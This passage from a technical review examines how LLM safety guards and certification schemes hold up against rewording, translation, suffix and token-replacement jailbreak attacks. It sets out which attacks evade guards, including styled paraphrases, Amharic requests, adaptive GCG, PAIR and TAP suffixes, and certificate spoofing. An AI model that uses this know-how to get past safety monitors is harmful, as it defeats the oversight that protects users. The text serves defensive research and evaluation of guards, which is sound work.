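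Pinneri and Louizos use a more cautious rule. If the scores have a longer tail towards the safe end, as they do here, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.3. If the longer tail is towards the unsafe end, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile.

The table shows the results in per cent. The flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one rewording changes the guard's label. Accuracy is the share of correct labels on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people marked as safe or unsafe.

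| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 50.9 | 18.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 28.4 | 15.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

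On average, the flip rate fell by about 58% and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, which is a good result for a method that needs no labels. However, each flip rate is the unweighted average of the rates for three groups of answers, which the guard originally scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. For the larger Llama Guard before training, these rates were 50%, 83% and 0.25%. If most answers were in the safe group, the share of all answers that flipped was far below the 44.5% average.

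The grouping can also make a guard look more stable when none of its verdicts has changed. Temperature scaling divides a guard's log-odds by a constant, which never moves a score across 0.5. Yet it reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%, because it moved answers from one group to another. Consistency training moves scores between groups too, so regrouping may account for part of the 58%. Reporting the share of all answers with at least one flip would avoid this problem.

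To test other kinds of rewording, the researchers had answers rewritten as Shakespearean verse, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which the guards had seen in training. Among confidently unsafe answers, the flip rate fell for all six guards, from a range of 20% to 85% to a range of 17% to 37%. It rose in four of the 18 combinations of guard and group, including from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian on confidently safe answers. Qwen apparently wrote these versions as well, so the test changes the instructions but not the model doing the rewriting. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that the training and test rewordings may share quirks of style, and they recommend testing on text written by people.

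They do not claim to have addressed adversarial attacks. They reword the chat model's answers, which an attacker doesn't write. But an attacker can ask the model to answer in a particular style, such as a pirate's. After training, at least one styled rewording still changed each guard's verdict on at least 17% of the answers it had confidently classified as unsafe.

### Consistently wrong verdicts

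A guard that labels every answer safe has a flip rate of zero. Pinneri and Louizos call this kind of robustness trivial, and they got something close to it when they used the mean as the target. Flip rates fell further than with their cautious rule, but accuracy dropped by about one point, and some guards no longer scored anything as confidently unsafe.

Their own rule reduces the problem but can't remove it. Suppose five wordings of a harmful answer score 0.05, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, where lower scores mean less safe. The scores have a tail at the low end, so the rule sets the target at 0.7, and training teaches the guard to miss the two wordings it had caught. Without labels, the procedure can't determine which group of scores is right.

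The smaller ShieldGemma's consistency improved the most, with its flip rate falling by 81%, but its accuracy afterwards was 49%, about chance level for a two-way choice. It would rank as the best of the six guards on a paraphrase test that counted only changes of verdict.

### Translating the request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) compares English rewording with translation in tests of guards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program or a bank account. Before each call, the guard reads the user's request, the record of the task so far and the proposed call, then decides whether to block the call.

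They used 1,220 proposed calls, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks based on 58 user requests. They translated each request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else unchanged. They also produced six English rewordings of each request: one with added typing errors, four in different styles written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one written by a person. To measure noise, they made trivial changes to the spacing and counted how many verdicts changed.

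The table shows 10 of the 19 guards. The two middle columns show how far the share of changed verdicts exceeds the guard's own noise. The last column shows the largest drop in recall, the share of unsafe calls that the guard blocks, in any language. All three columns are in percentage points.

| Guard | English rewording | Translation | Largest fall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent (7B) | 3.5 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
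| AgentDoG (4B) | 1.8 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (4B) | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Safiron (8B) | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Nemotron Nano (9B) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

English rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 points, averaged over six rewordings. The verdicts of ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, two guards trained specifically to judge agents, changed more. A single style could have a larger effect than these averages. For example, a wordy, polite style changed Nemotron 3 Nano's verdicts by 2.3 points.

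Guards that were stable under rewording also tended to be stable under translation. Across the 16 guards with usable results for both, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. The size of the change was less consistent. Qwen 3.5 changed more than twice as much as Nemotron 3.5 under rewording, but slightly less under translation.

Nemotron Nano 9B should worry developers most. Rewording moved it by only half a point, so it would have ranked among the more stable guards in an English paraphrase test. But on Amharic requests, its recall fell from 54.0% to 46.6%, so it let through about 26 more of the 352 unsafe calls. Few of its verdicts changed, but most of the changes were in the same direction. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 11.1% of its verdicts on Amharic, nearly three times as many, but its recall rose only slightly because the changes largely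 cancelled out.

The averages also don't show differences between requests. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts on Turkish overall, but on one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, it went from blocking 12% of calls to blocking 92%.

Changed verdicts are sometimes better. ShieldAgent was the least stable guard in the study, yet translation into German reduced the share of harmless calls it blocked from about 44% to 36%, with almost no loss of recall. Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable, but this had little to do with understanding languages. It gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request entirely, so it evidently judged the calls from the rest of the record. It blocked 97.7% of the unsafe calls and only 1.2% of the safe ones, but it might do worse on tasks where only the request shows whether a call is legitimate.

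Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that their uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow, because all the calls come from 58 requests. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two judge models and translations back into English. They also never reworded or translated the attack text. The experiment therefore measures how guard performance varies across users, and an attacker who rewords a malicious instruction could have a much larger effect.

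A robustness bound based on English-only paraphrases does not cover requests in Amharic. Monitoring traffic for changes could at least warn the developer that the test no longer matches what users send.

### Checking every point in a region

Formal verification can cover infinitely many points at once by working with vectors instead of texts. A language model turns each text into a vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe a general method in which the developer takes a sentence, generates rewordings, converts them all to vectors and draws a box around them. A verification program then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. One of their test cases is a user asking whether a chatbot is a robot, a question some laws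 would require the chatbot to answer truthfully however the user phrases it.

Such proofs become too loose to be useful in large language models, because small approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid this by verifying only a guard's last layer. It multiplies each coordinate xᵢ of the vector by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b to get a total z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1. In their guards, a high score means harmful. A higher z always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box is at the corner with the lowest z:

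z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits for coordinate i. If the score at this corner is above the guard's threshold, the guard flags every point in the box.

For example, suppose three harmful texts have the two-dimensional vectors (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). The smallest upright box around them runs from 2 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 3 in the second. The guard calculates z = x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 and flags a text if z is above zero, which corresponds to a score above 0.5. The lowest z in the box is at the corner (2, 3), where it is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the score is 0.62. The guard therefore flags every vector in the box, so the box is certified without sampling.

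However, an attack's vector may fall outside the box. A harmful text at (1, 3) has z = −0.5 and a score of 0.38, so the guard lets it through even though the certificate remains true. This is a serious weakness against an adaptive attacker. Every vector in a certified box scores above the threshold, so any text the attacker finds that gets past the guard must have a vector outside the box.

The box may also contain vectors that no text produces. Suppose the guard's constant is 0.5 instead of 1.5. All three texts still have z = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, but z is −0.5 at the corner (2, 3), so verification fails. The failure doesn't matter if no text has a vector near that corner, but this is hard to check because nobody can convert a vector back into a text. A narrow box tilted along the line through the three points would leave out the corner and pass verification, which is why both research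 teams rotate their boxes to fit the data.

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between vectors and texts the embedding gap. They describe a trade-off in which smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences that the developer hasn't already seen. In their experiments, regions built from rewordings were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences than regions of a fixed size around each sentence. Certificates over token edits avoid covering vectors that correspond to no text because they describe the covered texts directly.

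A region can also contain a text from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to reword a question in which a user asks whether they are chatting with a human, and it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the vectors for both questions lie in the same certified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

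### Coverage and safety holes

Kezins and colleagues trained three guards to detect toxic exchanges, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each guard, they drew a box around the vectors of 9,900 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen and counted how many of 100 other harmful ToxiGen exchanges fell inside. GPT-2's box contained 83 of them but also at least 44 of 100 harmless exchanges, so a guard that flagged everything in the box would block many harmless ones.

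Llama's box contained only 23 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Even if the box had passed verification, the certificate would not have covered the other 77%, which were ordinary, unaltered examples. Drawing a separate box around each cluster of examples raised the coverage to at most 28%.

Kezins and colleagues attribute the low coverage to Llama spreading its representations of harm over a vast region. The number of coordinates may explain much of the low coverage. In any one coordinate, a new vector from the same source has a 2/9,901 chance, or about 0.02%, of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, a new vector would stay within all the ranges 86% of the time for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, and 44% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. The GPT-2 figure is close to the measured 83%. Llama's measured coverage was even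 lower than 44%, perhaps because a box tilted to fit 9,900 examples in 4,096 dimensions overfits them.

Kezins and colleagues used all 10,000 harmful exchanges for verification. No guard passed with either one box or several, and the researchers describe these failures as safety holes. The guards do have holes, but running them on the exchanges is enough to reveal that. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80, and a box that contains a known miss can't pass. Ordinary testing also produces the text that the guard missed, whereas verification produces only a vector. It would be more informative to draw boxes around the exchanges that each guard catches and see whether any holes remain.

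They also tried replacing the box with a probability model, a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the harmful vectors. Because z is a weighted sum of the coordinates, it follows a mixture of normal distributions too, which makes the share above the threshold easy to calculate. For example, if z had a single normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, a guard with its threshold at zero would flag 93% of harmful vectors. The calculated shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

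Lowering the thresholds raised the share to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT. But at those thresholds, GPT-2 flagged 83 of 100 harmless exchanges and BERT flagged 59, which would make either guard unusable.

These probability certificates are distributional guarantees, but they are weaker than a bound computed from a count of failures because they have no confidence level and depend on how well the fitted model describes the data. The fit seems poor for BERT, which flagged 86 of 100 harmful exchanges from the same dataset at the threshold where the fitted model predicts 55%. Llama flagged all 100 at the threshold where its fitted model predicts 80%. It would be simpler to count how many exchanges in a fresh sample are flagged and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

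### An adaptive attack that did worse

In the *GuardrailAgent* test, up to 20 rounds of synonym substitution lowered the success rate of the 1,440 prompts from 4.9% to 1.4%. Fewer reworded prompts got past the input checks (3.3%, compared with 6.9% of the originals), and about 42% of those that did obtained a harmful answer, compared with about 71% for the originals. This supports the idea behind layered defences, that changes that hide a prompt from one check can expose it to another or make it less effective against the model. It is also evidence that paraphrasing does not always defeat a guard.

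But the rewording program weakened the attack. About 99 original prompts had passed all the input checks, while only 48 reworded ones did, so at least 51 prompts that would have got through failed after rewording. A human attacker would have left those prompts unchanged. An attacker who submitted both versions of every prompt would have succeeded with at least 4.9% of them, and with 6.3% if no prompt worked in both versions. When an adaptive attack succeeds less often than the unmodified one, the higher rate is the better estimate of the risk.

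If the 1,440 prompts were independent draws, 20 successes would give a 95% upper bound of about 2% on this program's success rate, and that bound would not apply to other programs. But the prompts seem to come from nine attack methods applied to the same 160 harmful requests, so they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Two other attacks in the same study, PAIR and the related method TAP, avoided detection more often. Both produce much more varied wording than synonym substitution does. With ChatGLM3-6B as the target, *GuardrailAgent* detected every prompt from several fixed-template attacks but missed 22% of those from TAP and 24% of those from PAIR. Some of the missed prompts may not have obtained harmful answers. But TAP and PAIR had adapted only to the unguarded model, and an attacker who could see the defence's responses would have more information to use.

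## Guarantees for every text within an edit limit

A certificate can cover an adaptive attacker if it gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every text in a threat set. The set has to be simple enough to allow a proof but still contain texts that attackers would use. Most certificates for language define the set by an edit limit, such as how many words an attacker may replace or how many tokens they may add.

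### Synonyms from a fixed table

Robin Jia and colleagues and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues published the first certificates of this kind in 2019, for small text classifiers such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may replace every word in a review, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. Both groups calculated the range of values that each layer of a network could produce when words were replaced with their synonyms, an approach related to the verified boxes around sentence vectors. The method worked only for networks that take whole words as input, whereas most language models split words into pieces.

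*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) removed that restriction with a form of smoothing. It makes many copies of the text, replacing each word at random with one from a list of up to 100 related words, then classifies the copies and returns the most common label. The certificate depends on how much the lists overlap. If "film" and "movie" have the same list, an attacker who swaps one for the other doesn't change the distribution of the random copies. If the two lists share 90 of their 100 words, the swap can affect at most 10% of the copies.

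For several words, the overlaps multiply. If the attacker replaces R words whose lists overlap with those of their synonyms by at least q₁ to q_R, the share of copies with any given label changes by at most

1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R.

Suppose one word in a review has an overlap of 90%, another has 80%, and every other word shares its list with all its synonyms. The total variation distance between the two distributions of copies is then at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the classifier gives the correct label to 90% of the copies, it still does so for at least 62% after an attack, even if the attacker replaces every word. This distance is hard to control for a neural paraphraser, but bounding it here requires only counting shared words.

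An ordinary classifier based on the language model BERT labelled 91% of film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under one published substitution attack. The smoothed version was certifiably correct on 87.35% of the reviews against every substitution in the table, apart from a small chance of error from sampling. On Amazon reviews, its certified accuracy was only 24.92%, though this was higher than the 14.00% that Ye and colleagues measured for the method of Jia and colleagues.

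Longer lists increase the overlaps but make the copies less faithful. With 20 words per list, a smaller classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 88.5% and a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000 words, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

These results are strong for the set they cover, but a reworded review is usually outside it. Reordering a sentence, dropping a word or using a synonym missing from the table is enough to exclude a review. Ye and colleagues leave words that are not in the table to future work.

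### Added tokens

Attacks such as GCG leave the harmful request intact and append a string to it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for this case. Their defence, Erase-and-Check, submits the prompt to a safety filter along with every version made by erasing up to d tokens from the end, and blocks it if the filter flags any of them. For a harmful request P and every suffix α of at most d tokens,

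Pr[Erase-and-Check blocks P + α] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P].

The guarantee holds because P itself is one of the versions the defence checks. Suppose P has 12 tokens, the attacker adds 6, and d is 10. The defence checks versions with 18, 17, 16 tokens and so on down to 8. The version with 12 tokens is P, because the defence has erased exactly what the attacker added. If the filter flags P, the defence blocks the prompt, regardless of how the filter classifies the other versions. Even an attacker who knows every detail of the filter can't prevent this check.

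With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ 20-token suffixes, and 21 calls to the filter cover them all. The theorem counts in tokens, so it applies only if the suffix starts at a token boundary. If an attacker appends letters that merge with the last word of the request into a new token, erasing tokens cannot restore the original word.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. By the theorem, these are also the certified detection rates under attack, so they can be computed without running an attack.

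The guarantee covers the worst-case suffix, but it holds only on average over requests. For requests from the same source, 120 detections without a miss give a 95% upper bound of about 2.5% on the filter's miss rate. An attacker also chooses the request, and the theorem gives no protection if the filter misses that request in its plain form. A rewording of P is another request, which the filter may or may not flag. This is why the defence did not help against the fluent jailbreaks in the August 2026 audit.

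The same argument works for larger threat sets, but the number of checks grows quickly. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the defence has to try erasing every block. If the attacker may scatter up to six tokens through the prompt, the defence has to try erasing every set of up to six tokens. For a submitted prompt of 20 tokens, that means checking 60,460 versions, including the prompt itself. With DistilBERT, checking for scattered insertions took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

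Each extra check is another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" looks much more harmful without its last three tokens. To reduce these errors, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to treat short, incomplete requests as harmless, and trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. When checking for added suffixes, the two versions of the defence passed at least 97% and 98% of harmless prompts. These prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, so the false alarm rate on long documents could be quite different.

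To save time, the researchers also tested a version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It still caught more than 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. But the proof depends on checking one particular shortened prompt, which this version includes only 30% of the time. The attack strings were also optimised against the plain filter, and an attacker who optimised against the random version might do better, so the researchers rightly claim no certificate for it.

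### Replaced tokens

If the attacker replaces parts of the request, erasing tokens can't restore it. A defence can instead hide tokens at random and classify what remains. Suppose the defence makes many copies of a prompt and hides each token in each copy independently with probability 0.9. A guard then labels every copy. The prompt's score is the share of copies labelled harmful, and the system blocks the prompt if the score is above 0.5.

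Now let an attacker replace d tokens. With probability 0.9ᵈ, a copy hides all d of them, and it then looks exactly like a copy of the original prompt. Only the remaining copies can receive a different label, so the score can fall by at most

1 − 0.9ᵈ.

If the original score is 0.9, four replacements leave a score of at least 0.9 − 0.344 = 0.556, which is above the threshold. With five, the lower bound falls to 0.490, below the threshold, so the certificate covers at most four replacements. It holds for any four positions and any new tokens.

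A paraphrase that replaces 12 of 20 tokens is well beyond the certificate's edit limit. The formula guarantees only a score of at least 0.18, which is too low to block the prompt.

Hiding more tokens would not help. A 20-token prompt already has only two visible tokens per copy on average, and 12% of the copies are completely blank. If the guard treats a blank text as harmless, the original score can't exceed 0.88. For a general hiding probability β, the highest score the method can guarantee after d replacements is then β^d − β^20. At d = 12, this is at most 0.19 for any β. It can exceed 0.5 only when d is four or less, and at d = 4 that requires β close to 0.9.

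### Finding the worst guard that fits the data

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* extends this reasoning to other kinds of random alteration. The tester knows the score of the original prompt x but not which altered copies the guard flags, so the certificate must hold for the least favourable guard with that score.

Finding that guard is a knapsack problem. Each possible copy z is an item whose weight is its probability under x and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt x′. The solver chooses copies for the guard to flag so that their total weight equals the known score and their total value is as small as possible. It adds the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, and may include only a fraction of the last one.

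Suppose again that three possible copies have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% under x, and 40%, 30% and 30% under x′. If the score of x is 90%, the solver takes all of the first two copies and half of the third. The score of x′ is then at least 40% + 30% + 15% = 85%. Subtracting the total variation distance of 10 percentage points would guarantee only 80%.

If the guard gives each copy a definite yes or no, the solver can't split the third copy. A score of at least 90% then requires the guard to flag all three, so x′ scores 100%. This version can give stronger certificates, but the computation can grow exponentially. The paper uses the fractional version for all its reported results.

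In the masking example, the solver needs only two groups of copies. Copies that show a replaced token have no value, because x′ never produces them, and their total weight is 1 − βᵈ. The solver takes this group first, which gives the same bound as before. The researchers prove that no better bound exists if the tester knows only the score of x. A stronger certificate needs more information about the guard, and they suggest using its scores on several reference prompts at once.

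The researchers certified guards built from four language models on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of replacements covered. The last row is the researchers' estimate of the most replacements that the meaning of the requests allows.

| Guard model | Hiding tokens | Replacing tokens at random | Replacing characters at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 characters |
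| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 characters |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 characters |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 characters |
| Limit set by meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 characters |

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. The defence altered each token with a probability of only 0.1, so the highest score the masking formula can guarantee is 0.1 after one replacement and 0.01 after two. A majority vote therefore could not certify even one replacement. The researchers instead set the threshold at 0.000046, so the guard blocks a prompt if it flags more than about one copy in 22,000. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified size to zero in the six configurations they examined.

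Using such a low threshold would take a lot of computation. The researchers drew a million copies of each prompt to compute its certificate. If an attack lowered a prompt's score to the threshold, a live system would need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of at least one flag. The threshold also has to let harmless prompts through, but the researchers chose it using a set of those prompts, so they have no independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

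They report larger certificates, averaging 6.57 replacements with masking on Llama-3-8B, for a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. In this setting, the first ten tokens of the request are fixed, and the system adds 20 pieces of padding to the end. The certificate covers replacements in the padding and in the request after its first ten tokens, but not a suffix of arbitrary length or a paraphrase that changes the opening words.

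### Attacks on the same defences

Certificates give a lower limit on robustness, and attacks give an upper limit. The same paper attacked four deterministic defences on three models, using 50 harmful requests and suffixes of 20 tokens. The defences were a perplexity filter and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. When the researchers prepared the suffixes against the undefended model, the defended systems refused 70% to 100% of the requests. When they prepared the suffixes against the defended system, the refusal rate was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of defence and model, and 2% in the other.

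This very large difference supports the general case for adaptive testing. But the attacker had full access to the model and the defence, which most real attackers lack, and the researchers say the defences may still be useful in practice. They also counted refusals by searching the answers for a fixed list of phrases. An answer without such a phrase is not necessarily harmful, so the figures may overstate how much harmful content the attack obtained.

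Three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, still refused 62% to 88% of the requests under the adaptive attack. But the researchers expect the true worst-case robustness to be low, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to make a guard classify a harmful request as harmless. The random alterations probably made successful suffixes harder to find without eliminating them. Nobody knows how robust these systems are to attacks that use more than the two tokens the certificates cover but fewer than the 20 used here.

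### Larger limits claimed in 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report certificates for many more tokens. Their defence keeps a fixed share of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt, hides the rest and takes a majority vote across the copies. They first fine-tune Llama-3-8B to handle incomplete prompts. They report that, with 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's attack success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and the certificates covered 14.6 token edits on average.

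The proof does not support those certificates. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token is visible in 70% of the copies. In the worst case, the guard changes its label on all of those copies, which reverses the vote. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every replaced token. The proof requires the leading label to be ahead by more than 2(1 − ρ), while the theorem requires only a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ. For one replacement with 70% of tokens kept, ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

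The table compares the reported certificates with the largest ones the proof's condition could allow. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median certificate | Most the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens | 1 token |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 tokens | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens | 0 |
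| 90% | 68.3% | 1 token | 0 |

Under this condition, a guarantee covering six replacements would cut the model's accuracy by about half. A developer could avoid most of that loss by hiding tokens only from a separate guard and letting the main model read the whole prompt. The low attack success rates may well be real, but they apply only to the attacks tested.

The threat set stated by Cheng and colleagues is also too broad. It includes insertions and deletions, but their theorem compares two prompts position by position, so it covers only replacements. Deleting the first word of a 20-token prompt shifts every later token, so a comparison by position may count up to 20 changes.

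Other work from 2026 adds a second kind of limit. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider guards that read a text and an image together. Their attacker may change up to d tokens and also move the image's pixel values by a total distance of at most ε. For the image alone, the certified distance is

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

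where σ is the amount of random noise added to the image, p is the original score, τ is the threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 0.9, the distance is 1.28σ at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.61σ at a threshold of 0.01, so a low threshold increases the certified size here too.

Separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough when an attacker can change both. Suppose changes to the text can lower a score of 0.9 by at most 0.3, and so can changes to the image. Either attack alone leaves a score of at least 0.6, but together they could lower it by up to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, which leaves 0.39. Delattre and colleagues certify against changes to both inputs at once, which matters most when a harmless caption and a harmless picture become harmful in combination. On a set of such cases, an older method that samples parts of each input independently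 certified none.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* limits both the number of changed tokens and how far each change moves the token's vector. It handles suffixes by adding padding of a fixed length and treating the attack as a replacement of that padding. With the limit on distance, replacing a word with a close synonym counts less than replacing it with an unrelated one. But an attacker has no reason to prefer small changes, and can choose words distant enough that the guarantee no longer applies.

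### Too narrow for paraphrases, too wide for meaning

For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a limit of two replacements covers about 195 billion texts. Nearly all of them are the original sentence with one or two nonsensical words, and hardly any are ordinary paraphrases. If an attacker asks a chatbot to rephrase the request more politely, the result will usually be outside the limit.

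Raising the edit limit brings in texts whose meaning differs from the original. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness* defines K as the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a request harmless. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K is 2. An attacker with two edits can then produce a harmless text, and a guard that always judged meaning correctly would have to change its label. Such a guard can be robust to at most K − 1 edits. The last row of the table of certified sizes gives the average of K − 1 over the 50 requests.

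The certificates for GPT-4o are therefore close to the most that a correct guard could achieve on these short requests, and more computing power would not make them much larger. With each request repeated five times, the limit set by meaning rose to 14.60 replacements, but masking certified only 6.84 on Llama-3-8B. Random masking hides words regardless of their importance, including ones the guard needs, which reduces the number of replacements it can certify.

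Defenders can reply that a guard doesn't need to follow meaning exactly. If it also blocks harmless texts that differ from a harmful request by a few tokens, few users will notice. Kumar and colleagues take this approach and certify only that harmful prompts stay blocked, since a user has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. This lets them block a prompt if any of its shortened versions is flagged. With a majority vote over these versions, the certificate could cover suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

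The reply is convincing for added text, because a harmful request with a strange ending is still worth blocking. It is weaker for replaced text, because changing one noun can turn a request for a bomb recipe into an ordinary request for a cake recipe.

### Certificates for attacked prompts

A certificate gives a distance around one text within which the label stays the same. It does not show whether that label is correct, and the text may already be an attack. This is the central objection in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Its example is a classifier that gives every input the same label and so receives a certificate everywhere, much like the guard that labels every answer safe.

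The masking example shows how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the paraphrase with 12 replacements lowers the harmful score from 0.9 to 0.18, the lowest value the formula allows. The guard then labels the text safe with a score of 0.82. The same formula certifies this label against three further replacements, since 0.82 − 0.27 is still above 0.5. An operator who sees "safe, certified for three tokens" may trust the result more than an uncertified one. Getting a system to issue a valid certificate for a wrong label is called certificate spoofing.

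The certificates limit how close a spoofed prompt can be to a harmful one. If the harmful prompt has a certificate for four token replacements and the spoofed prompt has one for three, no text can lie within both limits, because it would need both labels. The two prompts must then differ in at least eight tokens. This rules out spoofing by small edits, but a paraphrase can easily change that many tokens.

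Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker search, because they reveal where the label cannot change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal about an incoming text.

Erase-and-Check can be defended against the spoofing objection because Kumar and colleagues compute its certificate in advance, from unaltered harmful requests, and the defence never issues a certificate for a prompt it lets through. The other paper's certificates for guards likewise cover only harmful labels on known harmful requests. An attacked prompt that passes such a guard is a failure outside the threat set, but the guard doesn't certify it as safe. The objection applies in full to products that attach a certificate to each live decision.

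This answer makes the choice of test requests more important. If the filter flags each of these 520 requests, a developer can state that the guard blocks them with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The statement doesn't cover requests outside the test set. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness* states that its own guarantees are similarly limited to a specific guard, threshold, type of edit and set of requests, and recommends that developers use them alongside adversarial testing and monitoring.

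### Declared lists of rewordings

A developer can cover true paraphrases by listing them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates* (May 2026) uses declared finite lists, and the guarantee holds for every rewording on the list and no others. This is a worst-case guarantee over a small threat set, since an attacker may choose the worst item on the list. The rewordings can differ from the original in every word, which an edit limit of two tokens would not allow.

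Adding rewordings to the list can only lower the guaranteed catch rate or leave it unchanged. Suppose a guard catches each of 50 listed rewordings at least 96% of the time. If the developer adds ten more and the guard catches one of them only 71% of the time, the guarantee for the whole list drops to 71%. If the guard catches all ten at least 96% of the time, the guarantee stays at 96% but covers more texts. A developer who wants an impressive number therefore has a reason to keep the list short and easy. Two such certificates are comparable only if their lists are the same, or at least if one contains the other.

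The developer also has to finalize the list before the test. If the developer removes a rewording because the guard missed it, the certificate is still true for the remaining rewordings, but it leaves out the text an attacker would most want.

Lists of rewordings combine well with edit limits. If a filter flags all 1,000 listed rewordings of a request, Erase-and-Check extends the guarantee to each of them followed by any suffix of up to d tokens. With masking, each listed rewording has its own limit on replacements, and the threat set contains every text within that limit of at least one rewording. Even so, no list could include most of the ways to word a request of ordinary length.

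## Guarantees that do not depend on the attack's wording

Some designs restrict what the system can output or do without limiting the input. Their guarantees hold for every prompt because they require no assumptions about the prompt.

### Checking the answer with a model that never sees the prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant with a narrow job, such as a health service's chatbot. The attacker may submit any text to try to get an answer on a forbidden subject, such as how to commit tax fraud.

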